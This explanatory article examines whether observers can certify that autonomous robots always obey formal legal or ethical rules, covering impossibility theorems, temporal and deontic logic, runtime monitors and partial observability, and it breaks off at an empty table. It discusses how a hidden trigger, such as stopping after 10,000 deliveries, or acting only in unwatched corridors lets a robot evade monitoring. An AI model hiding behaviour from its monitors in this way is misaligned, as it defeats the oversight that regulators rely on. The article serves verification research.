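# Can an observer verify that an autonomous robot always obeys legal or ethical rules? The impossibility results and their limits

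## What the observer is asked to certify

An autonomous robot, such as a self-driving car, senses its surroundings and acts in them with little or no human intervention. Such robots can hurt people and break laws, so a regulator or buyer has reason to want a guarantee, before a robot goes into use, that it will always obey a particular, formally stated rule of law or ethics. The *observer* is the person or device outside the robot that has to give or refuse this guarantee.

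No method gives the right verdict for every robot. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) proved this in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, under stated assumptions about how robots work and what observers can do. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) generalised the result in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*.

Their theorems concern methods that must work for any robot, and many particular robots can still be certified. *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (Dennis and Slavkovik, 2018) describes one such case, a decision-making program called ETHAN that chooses between plans according to the ethical concerns each plan violates. Its verifiers replaced the planner with a component that generated plans labelled with random combinations of concerns, then ran a model checker, which examines every possible execution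 of a model of a system. The model checker confirmed that ETHAN selected a plan only if every other plan carried some more serious concern. The proof takes the labels as given, so it doesn't protect against a planner that labels plans wrongly.

### Where the question came from

Lin, Abney and Bekey (2011) wrote in *Robot ethics*, a survey of the ethical problems that robots raise, that one natural way to reduce the risk of harm from robots is to "program them to obey our laws or follow ...". This advice to robot builders leaves open how anyone else could find out whether they had succeeded.

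Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann opened their 2021 Utrecht University report with the sentence. They asked whether an observer who inspects and monitors a robot's program can always tell if the robot will always obey the given rules, in any interaction with other robots or humans. They knew of only a few earlier theoretical results. One, from 2014, was a constructed problem in which a robot could decide correctly only by working out whether another agent's program would ever stop. Dennis and Slavkovik had asked the practical question of how to build a machine so that a regulatory body can determine that its actual behaviour matches the ethical behaviour its makers describe.

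### A delivery vehicle and a school bus

Suppose a company operates a self-driving delivery vehicle, and the law has one rule for it: the vehicle must never pass a stopped school bus whose lights are flashing. This wording is made up for the example, and a real traffic code may contain exceptions that it omits.

The vehicle's program repeats an *operational cycle* for as long as the vehicle is switched on. In each cycle it reads its sensors, computes what to do and does it. In the 2022 model of Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, the robot has k input ports, which carry signals from a finite set Σ, and ℓ output ports, which carry signals from a finite set Γ. Each cycle therefore yields a pair (s, b), where the situation s belongs to Σ^k and the behaviour b belongs to Γ^ℓ. A special output, nil, means that the robot idles. The model also sets a fixed limit on the number of instructions in a cycle.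 If the program jams or exceeds the limit, the robot outputs nil and goes on to the next cycle, so it always responds in time.

A *run* is the unending sequence of such pairs, (s₀, b₀)(s₁, b₁)(s₂, b₂) and so on, that the robot produces in one course of events. For the delivery vehicle it is enough to distinguish two situations, "bus" (a stopped school bus with flashing lights is ahead) and "clear", and two actions, "drive" and "wait". One run might begin like this:

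(clear, drive) (clear, drive) (bus, wait) (bus, wait) (clear, drive) …

Each new situation depends on the surroundings and on what the robot has already done. The same program would produce a different run on a different street, or with a bus driver who lingers. L_R is the set of all runs that robot R can produce, over every sequence of situations it can encounter.

The rule is also a set of runs. Write P for the rule and L_P for the set of all runs that comply with it. For the school-bus rule, L_P contains every run in which the pair (bus, drive) never occurs. Nothing in this set refers to a particular vehicle or program. The definition that the theorems use is then short: robot R *satisfies P* when every run it can produce complies with P, or in symbols

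L_R ⊆ L_P.

A vehicle does not satisfy the rule if even one of its runs contains a single (bus, drive), however late or improbable, because the definition contains no probabilities and no tolerance. A vehicle that never leaves the depot satisfies the rule, since compliance in this sense doesn't depend on whether the robot is useful. Two vehicles with the same set of runs must receive the same verdict, even if their programs are very different.

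The vehicle in the depot satisfies the school-bus rule, but a vehicle that keeps driving no matter what is ahead does not. A rule that some robots satisfy and others do not is *non-trivial* in the basic sense. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen give obeying the traffic rules while driving as an example.

The formal definition is exact, but it applies to real streets only under two assumptions. The situation s consists of signals at the input ports. If mud covers the camera, the run records "clear", and the vehicle may pass a real bus without breaking the formal rule. Dennis and Slavkovik observe that most work on machine ethics assumes, usually without saying so, that the necessary information about the situation reaches the part of the system that reasons about it.

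The other assumption concerns the phrase "every run it can produce". Someone has to decide which courses of events are possible, and a proof about a robot in the physical world relies on a model of its environment. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* that such a model is necessarily incomplete, and that the proof is correct if the actual environment matches it. Dennis and Slavkovik report a case in which it didn't, involving a robot meant to intercept people heading into danger. Its verifiers modelled the robot on a grid of five by five squares and calculated how likely it was to rescue someone. Their figures differed greatly from those measured in experiments, largely because the modelled environment differed from the experimental one.

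### The action, the record and the robot

Suppose an autonomous vehicle comes up behind a stopped bus and waits. The claim that this was lawful is about one action. To check it, the observer needs to know the situation (a stopped bus), the action (waiting) and the text of the rule.

"The vehicle has driven lawfully since January" is a claim about the part of a run that has already happened. For the school-bus rule, the observer can determine whether it is true by searching a complete log for the pair (bus, drive), and later events cannot change the result.

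"The vehicle will always drive lawfully" is a claim about the robot. It covers every run the program can produce, including runs that never happen. Formally, it is L_R ⊆ L_P, and it is the only one of these claims that the theorems about whole robots address.

If the vehicle satisfies the rule, then each of its actions is lawful and so is every log it will ever produce, but a clean log does not establish that the vehicle satisfies the rule. For example, its program could count deliveries and stop waiting for buses once the count passes 10,000. The log would be clean up to that point, even though the claim that the vehicle satisfies the rule was false from the first day. A single recorded violation, however, is enough to refute that claim permanently.

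Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann distinguish properties of everything a robot does from properties of a specific interaction between two robots. The theorems about whole robots concern the first kind, so they do not imply that nobody can tell whether a robot has broken the law. The report also has a theorem about judging single actions of one robot towards another, but it is a separate result with its own assumptions.

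### What the observer has to work with

An observer may have up to four sources of information. The vehicle that counts its deliveries shows how they differ.

| Source | What it tells the observer about the counting vehicle |
|---|---|
| The program text | The instruction that ends the waiting after 10,000 deliveries is there to read, if the observer recognises what it does |
| A record of one run | Nothing is amiss until the vehicle meets a bus after its 10,000th delivery |
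| Tests of the observer's choice | A staged encounter with a bus finds nothing unless the test runs past the 10,000th delivery |
| The robot's internal state | The current count is visible, though the number means little without the program |

The theorems assume that the observer has extensive access to the robot. In the 2021 report, an observer who judges a whole robot has its program and can watch its actions for any finite period. An observer who judges an interaction also has live access to the internal state and operating data of both robots. The tester in the 2022 paper reads the complete program, then gives the robot one situation after another and can steer it through the beginning of any run it could produce. The tester must stop after a finite time and answer yes or no. Real observers will often have less access than this, so better disclosure will not remove the obstacles that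 the observers in these models face.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also leave learning out of their model, so robots with the same program follow the same fixed rules. If anything, this makes the observer's job easier. They argue that results proved for robots that cannot learn also hold for robots that can learn but do not.

A competent reader of the counting vehicle's program would find the fault in an afternoon, because the condition that triggers the bad behaviour is written out plainly and a working vehicle will obviously meet it one day. Finding such a fault becomes hard when nobody can predict from the program's text whether the triggering condition will occur, and there are examples of such conditions in the theory of computation.

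### Which questions an algorithm can settle

An *algorithm* is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out. A yes/no question about robot programs, such as "does this robot satisfy P?", is *decidable* if a single algorithm takes any robot program as input and always stops with the right answer.

Decidability is a property of a whole family of cases. For any single vehicle, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Undecidability means that no single procedure works for all robots, which does not by itself rule out a proof about a particular robot. Narrowing the family can also make the question decidable. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that the containment L_R ⊆ L_P is decidable when finite-state automata, machines with a fixed and finite number of internal states, define both sets.

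Some questions are only *semi-decidable*: an algorithm can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". "Can this vehicle ever break the school-bus rule?" is one such question. If any sequence of the two situations can occur, the observer can simulate the program on all sequences one cycle long, then two cycles long, and so on. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n cycles, and every simulation finishes because the number of instructions per cycle is capped. If the vehicle can break the rule, it does so after some finite number of cycles, so the search will in principle find the violation, although thirty cycles already give more than a billion sequences. If the vehicle always obeys the rule, the search runs forever without the observer learning that it will never find a violation.

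If a second algorithm could confirm every case of compliance, the observer could run the two side by side until one returned an answer, and the question would be decidable. So if compliance with the school-bus rule is undecidable, no algorithm can confirm compliance for every vehicle that complies.

The standard example of an undecidable question is the *halting problem*. In University at Buffalo's *The Halting Problem*, the question is whether a program exists that takes any program and an input for it, and outputs "yes" if the program halts on that input and "no" if it loops. One can output "yes" by running the given program and waiting for it to stop, but no program can also output "no" in every case where the given program loops.

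*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) sets out the proof in a few lines. Suppose a subroutine could correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. We could then write a program q that takes the text of any program p and uses the subroutine to check whether p would halt when given its own text as input. If p would halt, q loops forever; otherwise, q halts. When q is given its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so no such subroutine can exist.

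Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Lucas Alba (2021) partly supports a different history, in which Martin Davis named the problem, and apparently first stated it, in a 1958 book. Turing's own result is in one respect closer to robots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, his machines printed the digits of real numbers, so a well-behaved machine never halted but kept printing for ever. He showed that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it is well-behaved in this sense.

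Wiedermann and van Leeuwen stress that robot programs differ from the programs of classical computability theory because they are interactive, may never terminate, and answer each input within a bounded time. The undecidability of the halting problem therefore does not directly apply to the delivery vehicle. To apply the result to robots, one has to construct a robot whose obedience to the rule depends on whether some other program ever halts.

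## Writing the rule down and watching the robot: which rules a monitor can settle

To build such a robot, or to check any robot at all, one needs a rule with an exact meaning. A driver understands the school-bus rule at once, but as it stands it does not yet pick out a set of complying runs. Whoever turns it into one has to decide several things that the wording leaves open:

- When has the bus stopped? A bus that rolls at 1 km/h while its doors open is, strictly speaking, still moving. The drafter might count any speed below 2 km/h as stopped.
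- At what distance does the rule apply? The vehicle may clearly keep driving while the bus is 200 metres away.
- What counts as passing? The model of the vehicle has only the actions "drive" and "wait", so the drafter has to say at which point driving becomes passing.
- Which exceptions apply? The bus may be standing on the far side of a divided road, or a police officer may be waving traffic past it.

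Suppose the drafter decides that "bus" is true whenever a school bus with flashing lights is less than ten metres ahead on the same carriageway and moving at less than 2 km/h, and that any driving then counts as passing. These numbers are invented, but every formalisation needs numbers like them. A vehicle that inches forward from nine metres to eight breaks the formal rule, though few police officers would object. Worse, if a bus eight metres ahead halts and switches on its lights, the vehicle behind it breaks the rule in that same cycle, before it has had time to brake. The drafter could fix this by allowing three seconds to stop, which would turn the prohibition into a duty with a deadline.

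Once the basic statements have definitions, the rule itself is short. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for describing unending sequences of states, in each of which a basic statement such as "bus" is either true or false. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), it has operators for time:

- G p: p holds in this cycle and in every later one.
- F p: p holds in this cycle or in some later one.
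- X p: p holds in the next cycle.
- p U q: q holds in this cycle or some later one, and p holds in every cycle before that.

The school-bus rule becomes G ¬(bus ∧ drive). With an exception for the police officer, it becomes G ((bus ∧ drive) → waved-on). L_P is the set of runs for which the formula is true. A drafter who forgets the exception therefore chooses a smaller L_P, and a vehicle that obeys the officer will fail the check.

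Putting a rule into formal logic can also expose faults in the rule. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Intel's proposal for how self-driving cars should avoid collisions, was originally written as equations of motion and driving policies, not in formal logic. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated part of RSS into a formal logic to work out what follows from it. In a fuller version, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), they showed that a car can obey the RSS rules they formalised and still facilitate an accident, and concluded that RSS needs refining.

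### Open terms and the logic of duty

Suppose the law also requires the vehicle to keep a "reasonable" distance from the car in front. A drafter can use "the distance is reasonable" as a basic statement in a formula, but then something has to assign it a value of true or false in every cycle.

One way to make a rule checkable is to set a numerical threshold. RSS models cars as moving points and derives a minimum safe distance from their motion. An observer can check whether a vehicle kept that distance, but a verdict of compliance means only that it did, and a court might still find the distance unreasonable on an icy road.

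The drafter could instead let a human judge decide, case by case, whether the word applies. This works for runs that have already happened, but it leaves L_P undefined for future runs, so the question whether L_R ⊆ L_P has no exact meaning yet. The difficulty is greater for ethical rules, because ethical guidelines for robots are, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write, "as necessary as they are ambiguous".

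Some authors object to temporal logic for a different reason, which applies even when every word has a definition. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas ask their readers to compare four statements:

- The car *will* change lanes.
- The car *can* change lanes.
- The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes.
- The car *ought to* change lanes.

No two of these are equivalent. A car that hits a slippery patch may change lanes without having seen to it, and a car that ought to change lanes may fail to do so. LTL describes what happens but has no operators for ability, agency or obligation.

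G p does not express "the car ought always to do p", because whenever G p is true, p is true now. If G p stated a duty, whatever is obligatory would actually happen, which is false of any agent that can break a rule. We also couldn't reason about what the agent should do after a breach. If G p is true and p is false, we have a contradiction, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. We could then derive "having passed the bus, the vehicle ought to speed up" as well as "having passed the bus, the vehicle ought to stop and report it".

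*Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission, avoids this. The version that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use comes from the philosopher John Horty and has the name Dominance Act Utilitarianism. It represents the future as a branching tree. Each complete branch, or history, has a number that measures how good it is, and an action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. One action is better than another if its outcomes are preferable whatever the other agents do, and an action is optimal if no available action is better. The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. In symbols, the condition is

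K ⊆ |A| for every optimal action K,

where |A| is the set of histories in which A holds.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a car behind a slower one. It can stay in its lane, or overtake through the oncoming lane and risk a head-on collision. Every history in which it stays is better than every history in which it overtakes, so it ought to stay. If it overtakes anyway, it reaches a later moment with new choices, where it ought to get back into its lane. The logic therefore yields a duty even for a car that has already violated an earlier one.

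The objection shows that LTL is a poor language for deriving duties, but not that an LTL formula is a poor test of runs. When a monitor checks G ¬(bus ∧ drive), nobody infers from the duty that the vehicle waited. If the vehicle passes the bus, the formula is false of that run. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas themselves keep a temporal logic as a component of their system and claim that temporal logics are not appropriate "on their own" for reasoning about norms.

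Their checking algorithm also uses a model of a system to determine whether the system *has* a given obligation, whereas the certifier wants to know whether the robot will *meet* it.

Still, a rule loses some information when it becomes a set of runs. L_P doesn't distinguish a vehicle that passes the bus and then reports itself from one that passes the bus and speeds away, since both fall outside it. To tell them apart, the drafter has to write the duty to report as a separate rule. Permissions are also lost, because no run can break one. RSS permits cars to drive assertively, for example, but this gives a monitor nothing to check.

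### What a finite log can settle

A run never ends, so an observer has only a finite part of it. The useful question is what that part implies about the whole run. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart answer it in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2007) with two notions from Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. Let u be a finite log.

- u is a *bad prefix* for a rule if no unending continuation complies: uw ∉ L_P for every w.
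- u is a *good prefix* if every unending continuation complies: uw ∈ L_P for every w.

A monitor in their sense reads the log as it grows and reports "violated" on a bad prefix, "fulfilled" on a good prefix and "not yet known" otherwise. The first two verdicts are final because extending a bad or good prefix never changes its status.

Their worked example is a C++ program. Some objects are created before the main part of the program starts, in an order that the language does not fix. If a thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) starts during this phase, the locks it needs may not exist yet. The rule is that no thread may start until initialisation is complete, written ¬spawn U init. The monitor reports "violated" if a thread starts too early and "fulfilled" if initialisation comes first, and nothing that happens later can change either verdict. Until one of these events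 occurs, it reports "not yet known".

A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report the rule as either true or false during the waiting period, and Bauer and colleagues consider both misleading. An observer who sees "no violation" needs to know whether a violation can still occur.

They also show how to build such a monitor automatically from any LTL formula. The method constructs one automaton that accepts runs satisfying the formula and a second that accepts runs violating it. For each state of each automaton, it computes whether any accepted run starts there. A log is a bad prefix if no accepted run starts from any state it can reach in the first automaton, and a good prefix if the same is true in the second. The monitor follows both automata at once and reports a good or bad prefix at the earliest possible cycle.

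In the worst case, the number of states in the finished monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues avoid one of the two exponential steps by computing each of the monitor's states only when the log reaches it.

A simpler method rewrites the formula after every cycle to state what the rest of the run must still satisfy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention a person who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow. If today passes without a visit, the remaining duty is to visit tomorrow. If tomorrow also passes without one, the formula becomes "false" and the monitor reports a violation.

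In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that this method, called formula progression, gives the right verdicts. The remaining formula is trivially true exactly when the log is a good prefix, and trivially false exactly when the log is a bad one. In practice, the monitor also has to detect when a complicated formula is trivially true or false. This can take a lot of computation, and faster simplification methods may miss some cases.

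Formula progression shows fairly precisely where the argument about obligation applies. Temporal logic can keep track of an open duty, but after a breach the formula becomes "false", and nobody can work out from that what the robot should do next.

### Monitorable rules

For some rules, the monitor never gets beyond "not yet known". Researchers call a rule *monitorable* if monitoring can be of some use for it, but they disagree on exactly what this means. Their most cited definition comes from Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks. As *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) restates it, a rule P is monitorable after a finite log s if some finite continuation r makes sr a good or a bad prefix for P, which means that a final verdict is still possible.

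This definition makes monitorability relative to a log, so calling a rule monitorable requires saying which logs count. The strict reading requires that a verdict remain possible after every finite log, while the weak reading requires this for only some log. Bauer and colleagues adopt the strict reading. They call a log *ugly* for a rule if no finite continuation makes it good or bad, and they call the rule monitorable if it has no ugly logs. Pnueli and Zaks call a rule non-monitorable when no log makes a verdict possible, so Aceto and colleagues think they had the weak reading in mind.

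The two readings give different answers for this rule, adapted from an example by Aceto and colleagues: the vehicle must either pass a safety check before its first delivery or go back for inspection again and again for ever. If the check comes first, the monitor reports "fulfilled". If a delivery comes first, the vehicle obeys the rule only if the inspections never stop. No finite log can show whether they will, so the monitor can never report a verdict. The rule is therefore monitorable only on the weak reading.

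The choice matters for a traffic code, which is a combination of many rules. Amjad and colleagues prove that if two rules are monitorable in the strict sense, so is the requirement to obey both. This fails in the weak sense. Consider these two rules:

- The vehicle returns for inspection again and again for ever, or its lights are on in the second cycle.
- The vehicle returns for inspection again and again for ever, or its lights are off in the second cycle.

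A monitor can sometimes report "fulfilled" for either rule alone. But the lights cannot be both on and off in the second cycle, so the vehicle can obey both rules only if it keeps returning for inspection forever, and a monitor cannot tell from any log whether it will.

### Five rules and their verdicts

The following table applies the definitions to five rules for the delivery vehicle. The "requests" are requests for data from a traffic authority.

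| Rule | Formula | Final verdicts that a monitor can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Never drive when a stopped school bus is ahead | G ¬(bus ∧ drive) | Only "violated" |
| Answer every request within two cycles | G (request → (answer ∨ X answer ∨ X X answer)) | Only "violated" |
| Register with the authority at some time | F register | Only "fulfilled" |
| Answer every request at some time | G (request → F answer) | Neither |
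| Give way to pedestrians from two groups alike | No formula about a single run | None from one run: the observer has to compare two |

The entry for the prohibition follows from the definitions in a few steps. Let u be a finite log.

1. Suppose u contains the pair (bus, drive). Whatever the vehicle does afterwards, the whole run still contains this pair, so no continuation complies. The log is a bad prefix, and the monitor reports "violated".
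2. Suppose u does not contain the pair. The run could continue with (clear, drive) for ever, and would then comply. So u is not a bad prefix.
3. The same log could also continue with (bus, drive), and the run would then break the rule. So u is not a good prefix either, and the monitor reports "not yet known".

No log is a good prefix, so the monitor never reports "fulfilled", but it reports every violation in the cycle where it happens. Rules whose violations always show up in a finite log are called *safety* rules. The duty with a deadline is also a safety rule, because once a request and the two cycles after it have gone by without an answer, no later answer can undo the violation. The monitor can never report this duty "fulfilled" either, since a vehicle that has met every deadline so far may still miss the next one.

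The monitor can never report "fulfilled" for the deadline rule because the rule applies to every request. For a duty that arises only once, such as registering within the first hundred cycles, the monitor can reach either final verdict.

With a one-time duty that has no deadline, a monitor can confirm compliance but never a violation, which is the reverse of a prohibition. Once the vehicle has registered, it has met the duty whatever it does next. Until then it may still register or may never do so, and even a vehicle that has been on the road for ten years without registering has not yet broken the rule.

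The recurring duty without a deadline combines the difficulties of both. Take any finite log u, of any length and with any contents.

1. Continue it with an answer in every cycle for ever. Every request in u eventually gets an answer, and so does every later request. This run complies, so u is not a bad prefix.
2. Continue it instead with a request in every cycle and never an answer. This run does not comply, so u is not a good prefix.

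Since u could be any log, no log settles whether the robot obeys the rule. Amjad and colleagues use the same formula as their example and conclude that no monitor will ever be useful for it. This is a problem for people who draft rules, because "every request must receive an answer" looks like an ordinary legal duty. Adding a deadline makes violations detectable, but it also changes the rule, since a vehicle that misses the deadline by answering on the third cycle would have complied with the original. For an observer to enforce the rule by watching, someone has to choose a deadline.

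Many real requirements combine several of these types. For example, the company might require its vehicle never to pass a stopped school bus and to deliver its parcel eventually. A monitor will report the vehicle if it passes such a bus. If the vehicle instead waits forever behind an abandoned bus, it breaks the requirement, but the monitor never reports the violation.

If an observer somehow knew that the monitor for a safety rule would report "not yet known" for ever, the observer could conclude that the run complied. Bauer and colleagues show that this does not hold for every monitorable rule. One of their formulas fits a rule for a vehicle awaiting a permit. Until the permit comes, the vehicle must either drive under remote supervision or stay on a test track, and if the permit never comes, it must be under supervision the whole time. In that case, a vehicle that is always under supervision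 complies, and one that stays on the test track without supervision does not. The monitor reports "not yet known" for ever in both cases, even though a final verdict remains possible at every moment.

### Rules that compare runs

The rule in the last row of the table is different because no set of individual runs can represent it. Suppose each pedestrian belongs to group A or group B, and the rule is to treat the two groups alike. In each run, the vehicle meets only one pedestrian and either waits or drives on.

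A robot that always waits treats the groups alike, and so does a robot that never waits. If some set L_P represented the rule, it would have to contain every run of both. A third robot waits for pedestrians from group A but drives on in front of those from group B. Its runs with group A pedestrians are also runs of the first robot, and its runs with group B pedestrians are also runs of the second. All its runs would therefore be in L_P, and it would satisfy the rule even though it does not treat the groups alike.

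So equal treatment is a property of the robot's whole set of runs, which computer scientists call a *hyperproperty*. The condition L_R ⊆ L_P cannot express equal treatment when the relevant encounters happen in separate runs. If the vehicle meets pedestrians from both groups in the same run, a drafter can write a rule that compares those encounters within a single log.

An observer can still find a violation by comparing logs of two runs that match in every relevant respect except the pedestrian's group, if the vehicle acts differently in them. On real streets the light, the traffic and the pedestrian's speed will differ as well, so someone has to decide which differences are relevant, which is the problem of open terms again. An observer who can stage encounters has a much better chance of getting a matching pair than one who only collects logs.

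### From a verdict on a run to a verdict on the robot

A monitor checks one run, but a certifier needs to know whether the robot always obeys the rule. A verdict of "violated" answers that question, since a single violation shows that the robot does not always obey. The observer can establish this without access to the program. Bauer and colleagues point out that monitoring works on a black box, a system for which nobody has a model.

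A verdict of "fulfilled" for one run does not show that the robot satisfies the rule in every run. Suppose the vehicle registers with the authority on its first day. The duty to register is then permanently fulfilled in this run, and the verdict is correct. But if the program registers only when it finds a mobile signal at start-up, it would never register in a depot without one, so the robot does not satisfy the rule in general.

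A verdict of "not yet known" does not imply that the robot will obey the rule or that it will break it. Under the school-bus rule, a lawful vehicle never receives any other verdict, and the vehicle that counts its deliveries receives the same one until it drives past a bus. The verdict is the same after ten million cycles of good conduct as after ten, because the definition of a good prefix does not depend on the log's length. Good conduct can serve only as statistical evidence, which requires assumptions about how future situations resemble past ones.

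The definitions of good and bad prefixes cover every conceivable continuation, including those the robot's program could never produce. For example, a robot whose program only waits satisfies the school-bus rule, and anyone who reads the program can see this. The monitor doesn't read the program, so it can't rule out that the robot will drive in the next cycle.

A monitor also detects a breach of a prohibition too late to prevent it. The shortest bad prefix ends with the forbidden action itself, so the monitor reports the violation only once the vehicle is already passing the bus. Preventing the action requires a component that checks it before the robot carries it out.

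### When the observer misses some actions

Everything so far assumes that the log is complete. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, point out that this is often unrealistic. Speed cameras are expensive, for example, so traffic authorities install a few at critical places.

Missing observations affect duties and prohibitions differently. In their model, each norm applies in particular situations and concerns one action, and the monitor gives a verdict on each application of a norm at each step. For a duty, seeing the required action is enough to report compliance, but the monitor can report a violation only if it knows every robot's action at that step and can therefore rule out the required one. For a prohibition, seeing the forbidden action is enough to report a violation, and only compliance requires complete observation. In all other cases the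 verdict is "unknown". A gap in the record can therefore hide a violation or leave correct behaviour unproven.

Criado and Such propose inferring some of the missing actions from the ones the monitor observed. In their example, three robots move between six offices, a to f. No robot may enter an office that another robot occupies, and cameras cover only some of the corridors. Robot 1 starts in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. At the first step, a camera records robot 1 moving from a to b, while the other two robots move off camera. A monitor that relies only on the recorded actions finds no violation.

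At the next step, a camera records robot 3 moving from a to b. Robot 3 must therefore have been in a after the first step. It started in e, so it moved from e to a, and robot 1 occupied a at the time. The monitor has *identified* a violation, including the action that caused it.

Robot 2 never appears on camera, but from d it could only have gone to a or e, and other robots occupied both, so it broke the rule either way. In the paper's terms, the monitor has *discovered* a violation without knowing which action broke the rule. The same reasoning applies to good and bad prefixes. If every complete log compatible with what the observer saw is bad, the observer may report "violated" without knowing which log is the true one.

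Criado and Such give two algorithms for this. The full version looks for every combination of unobserved actions that fits the observations and keeps only the actions common to all of them. Its running time grows exponentially in the worst case. The approximate version considers each unobserved robot separately and runs in polynomial time, which grows far more slowly with the number of robots and actions.

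They tested both in simulated buildings, with robots that moved at random. They ran each simulation 100 times, for 100 steps each time. The table gives the share of violations that each monitor detected in buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, which were too large for the full version.

| Corridors with a camera | Traditional monitor | Approximate: identified | Approximate: discovered |
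|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With cameras in 60% of the corridors, the traditional monitor missed 45% of the violations and the approximate monitor missed 19%. In buildings with at most ten offices and five robots, where the full monitor was feasible, it detected 88% of violations at the same camera coverage, compared with 56% for the traditional monitor. In those buildings, the approximate monitor identified as many violations as the full one and discovered a further 3%.

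The approximate monitor's advantage depends heavily on how freely the robots can move. In another experiment on the large buildings, Criado and Such varied the number of corridors and chose the number of cameras at random. With only as many corridors as offices, the approximate monitor identified 98% of violations and the traditional one 51%, because there were few possible explanations for where a robot had gone. When corridors connected every office to every other, the approximate monitor identified 49% and discovered another 7%, while the traditional one identified 42%. A delivery vehicle in a city has far more options than a robot in a sparse network of corridors, so the results for fully connected offices are probably the better guide to what an observer on the street could expect.

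They also ran simulations with randomly generated actions and norms, including duties as well as prohibitions. With a 60% chance of observing each action, the traditional monitor detected 42% of violations in the small scenarios, the approximate one 55% and the full one 68%. In these simulations, the approximate monitor was faster than the full one but detected fewer violations, because some actions are possible only in combination with others and it does not search through the combinations.

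All these figures come from simulations in which the monitor knew what every robot could do and only the robots' actions changed the world. The algorithms avoid false accusations only under these conditions. If the map of the building omitted a corridor from office d to an empty office, robot 2 might have taken that corridor, and the monitor would have wrongly reported a violation.

The simulated robots also did not try to avoid the cameras. If a robot broke the rule only in unwatched corridors, the traditional monitor would never detect the violation, and the reconstructing monitors would detect it only when no lawful behavior could explain the other observations.

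## Reading the program: why no general procedure can certify a robot

An observer who reads the program can certify a robot that only waits, which a monitor cannot do even though the case is so simple. The program determines what the robot does in every situation, including ones that have never come up, so someone who could fully understand any program would not need a log.

A theorem from the 1950s limits what an observer can establish by reading an ordinary program, which takes an input, computes and stops. The theorem does not directly apply to robots, and van Leeuwen and Wiedermann needed two new constructions to prove similar results for them.

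### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input. For example, "outputs the square of every number it receives" is semantic, but "has at most 100 lines" is not, and anyone can check the latter by counting.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide a semantic property, except for the trivial ones that every program has or that no program has. The proof turns a test for the property into a test for halting:

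1. Take a program that never outputs anything, and suppose that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, work with the opposite property instead.)
2. Since the property is non-trivial, some program b has it.
3. Given any program a and any input i, write a new program t. Whatever input t receives, it first runs a on i, ignores the result, and then does what b would do.
4. If a halts on i, then t gives the same outputs as b and has the property. If a does not halt on i, then t never outputs anything and lacks the property.

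An algorithm that decided the property could therefore examine t to decide whether a halts on i. No algorithm can decide this for every a and i.

Obedience to a rule also depends only on behaviour, but Rice's theorem does not directly settle the certifier's question. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen list several differences between robots and ordinary programs that affect particular steps of the proof.

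Program t produces no output while it runs a. In a robot, the limit on instructions would cut this computation off in the first cycle. The program in step 1 also has no exact counterpart, because a robot produces something in every cycle. The closest thing is an idle robot, whose unending sequence of nils, like any other run, may comply with the rule or break it. Step 3 assumes that any two programs can be joined into one. This may not make sense for robots of different designs or brands, because nobody can switch a delivery vehicle over to a surgical robot's program.

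### Same cognition, different actions

The 2021 proof by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann avoids joining two robots. It uses a single robot and swaps only its actions. For this it needs a stricter notion of non-triviality than "some robots satisfy the rule and others do not". A rule P is non-trivial in the 2021 sense if there is a robot with a program ρ such that:

- While the robot runs ρ, its actions always satisfy P.
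- Each action that ρ's planning part can issue has an alternative (possibly the same action), and so does the part of ρ that carries actions out.
- If all the alternatives replaced the originals at the start of a later cycle, the program would still be valid and would keep running without interruption, but it would no longer always satisfy P. The situations in which it breaks P must occur with non-zero probability.

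The program ρ must also be *structured*, meaning that each block of its planning part may first compute something and then issues an action, which the acting part carries out unchanged. The swap therefore doesn't affect the robot's sensing or reasoning. For the school-bus rule, it is enough to replace one action, the "wait" that ρ would issue behind a stopped bus, with "drive".

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated on real robots how small such a change can be. They put two humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons on the floor, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. One robot stood in for a human who did not know which button was correct, and the other was an assistant that knew.

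About once a second, the assistant considered five options: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point at the left or right button. For each option it predicted where both robots would end up, on the assumption that the "human" would follow any advice. It then gave each robot's predicted position a score,

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the distance from the wrong button. A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one well away from it scores close to 1. The assistant took the option with the highest total value, provided that the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2. Vanderelst and Winfield ran the experiment with three versions of the line that computes this total value.

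| Version | Value of an option | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
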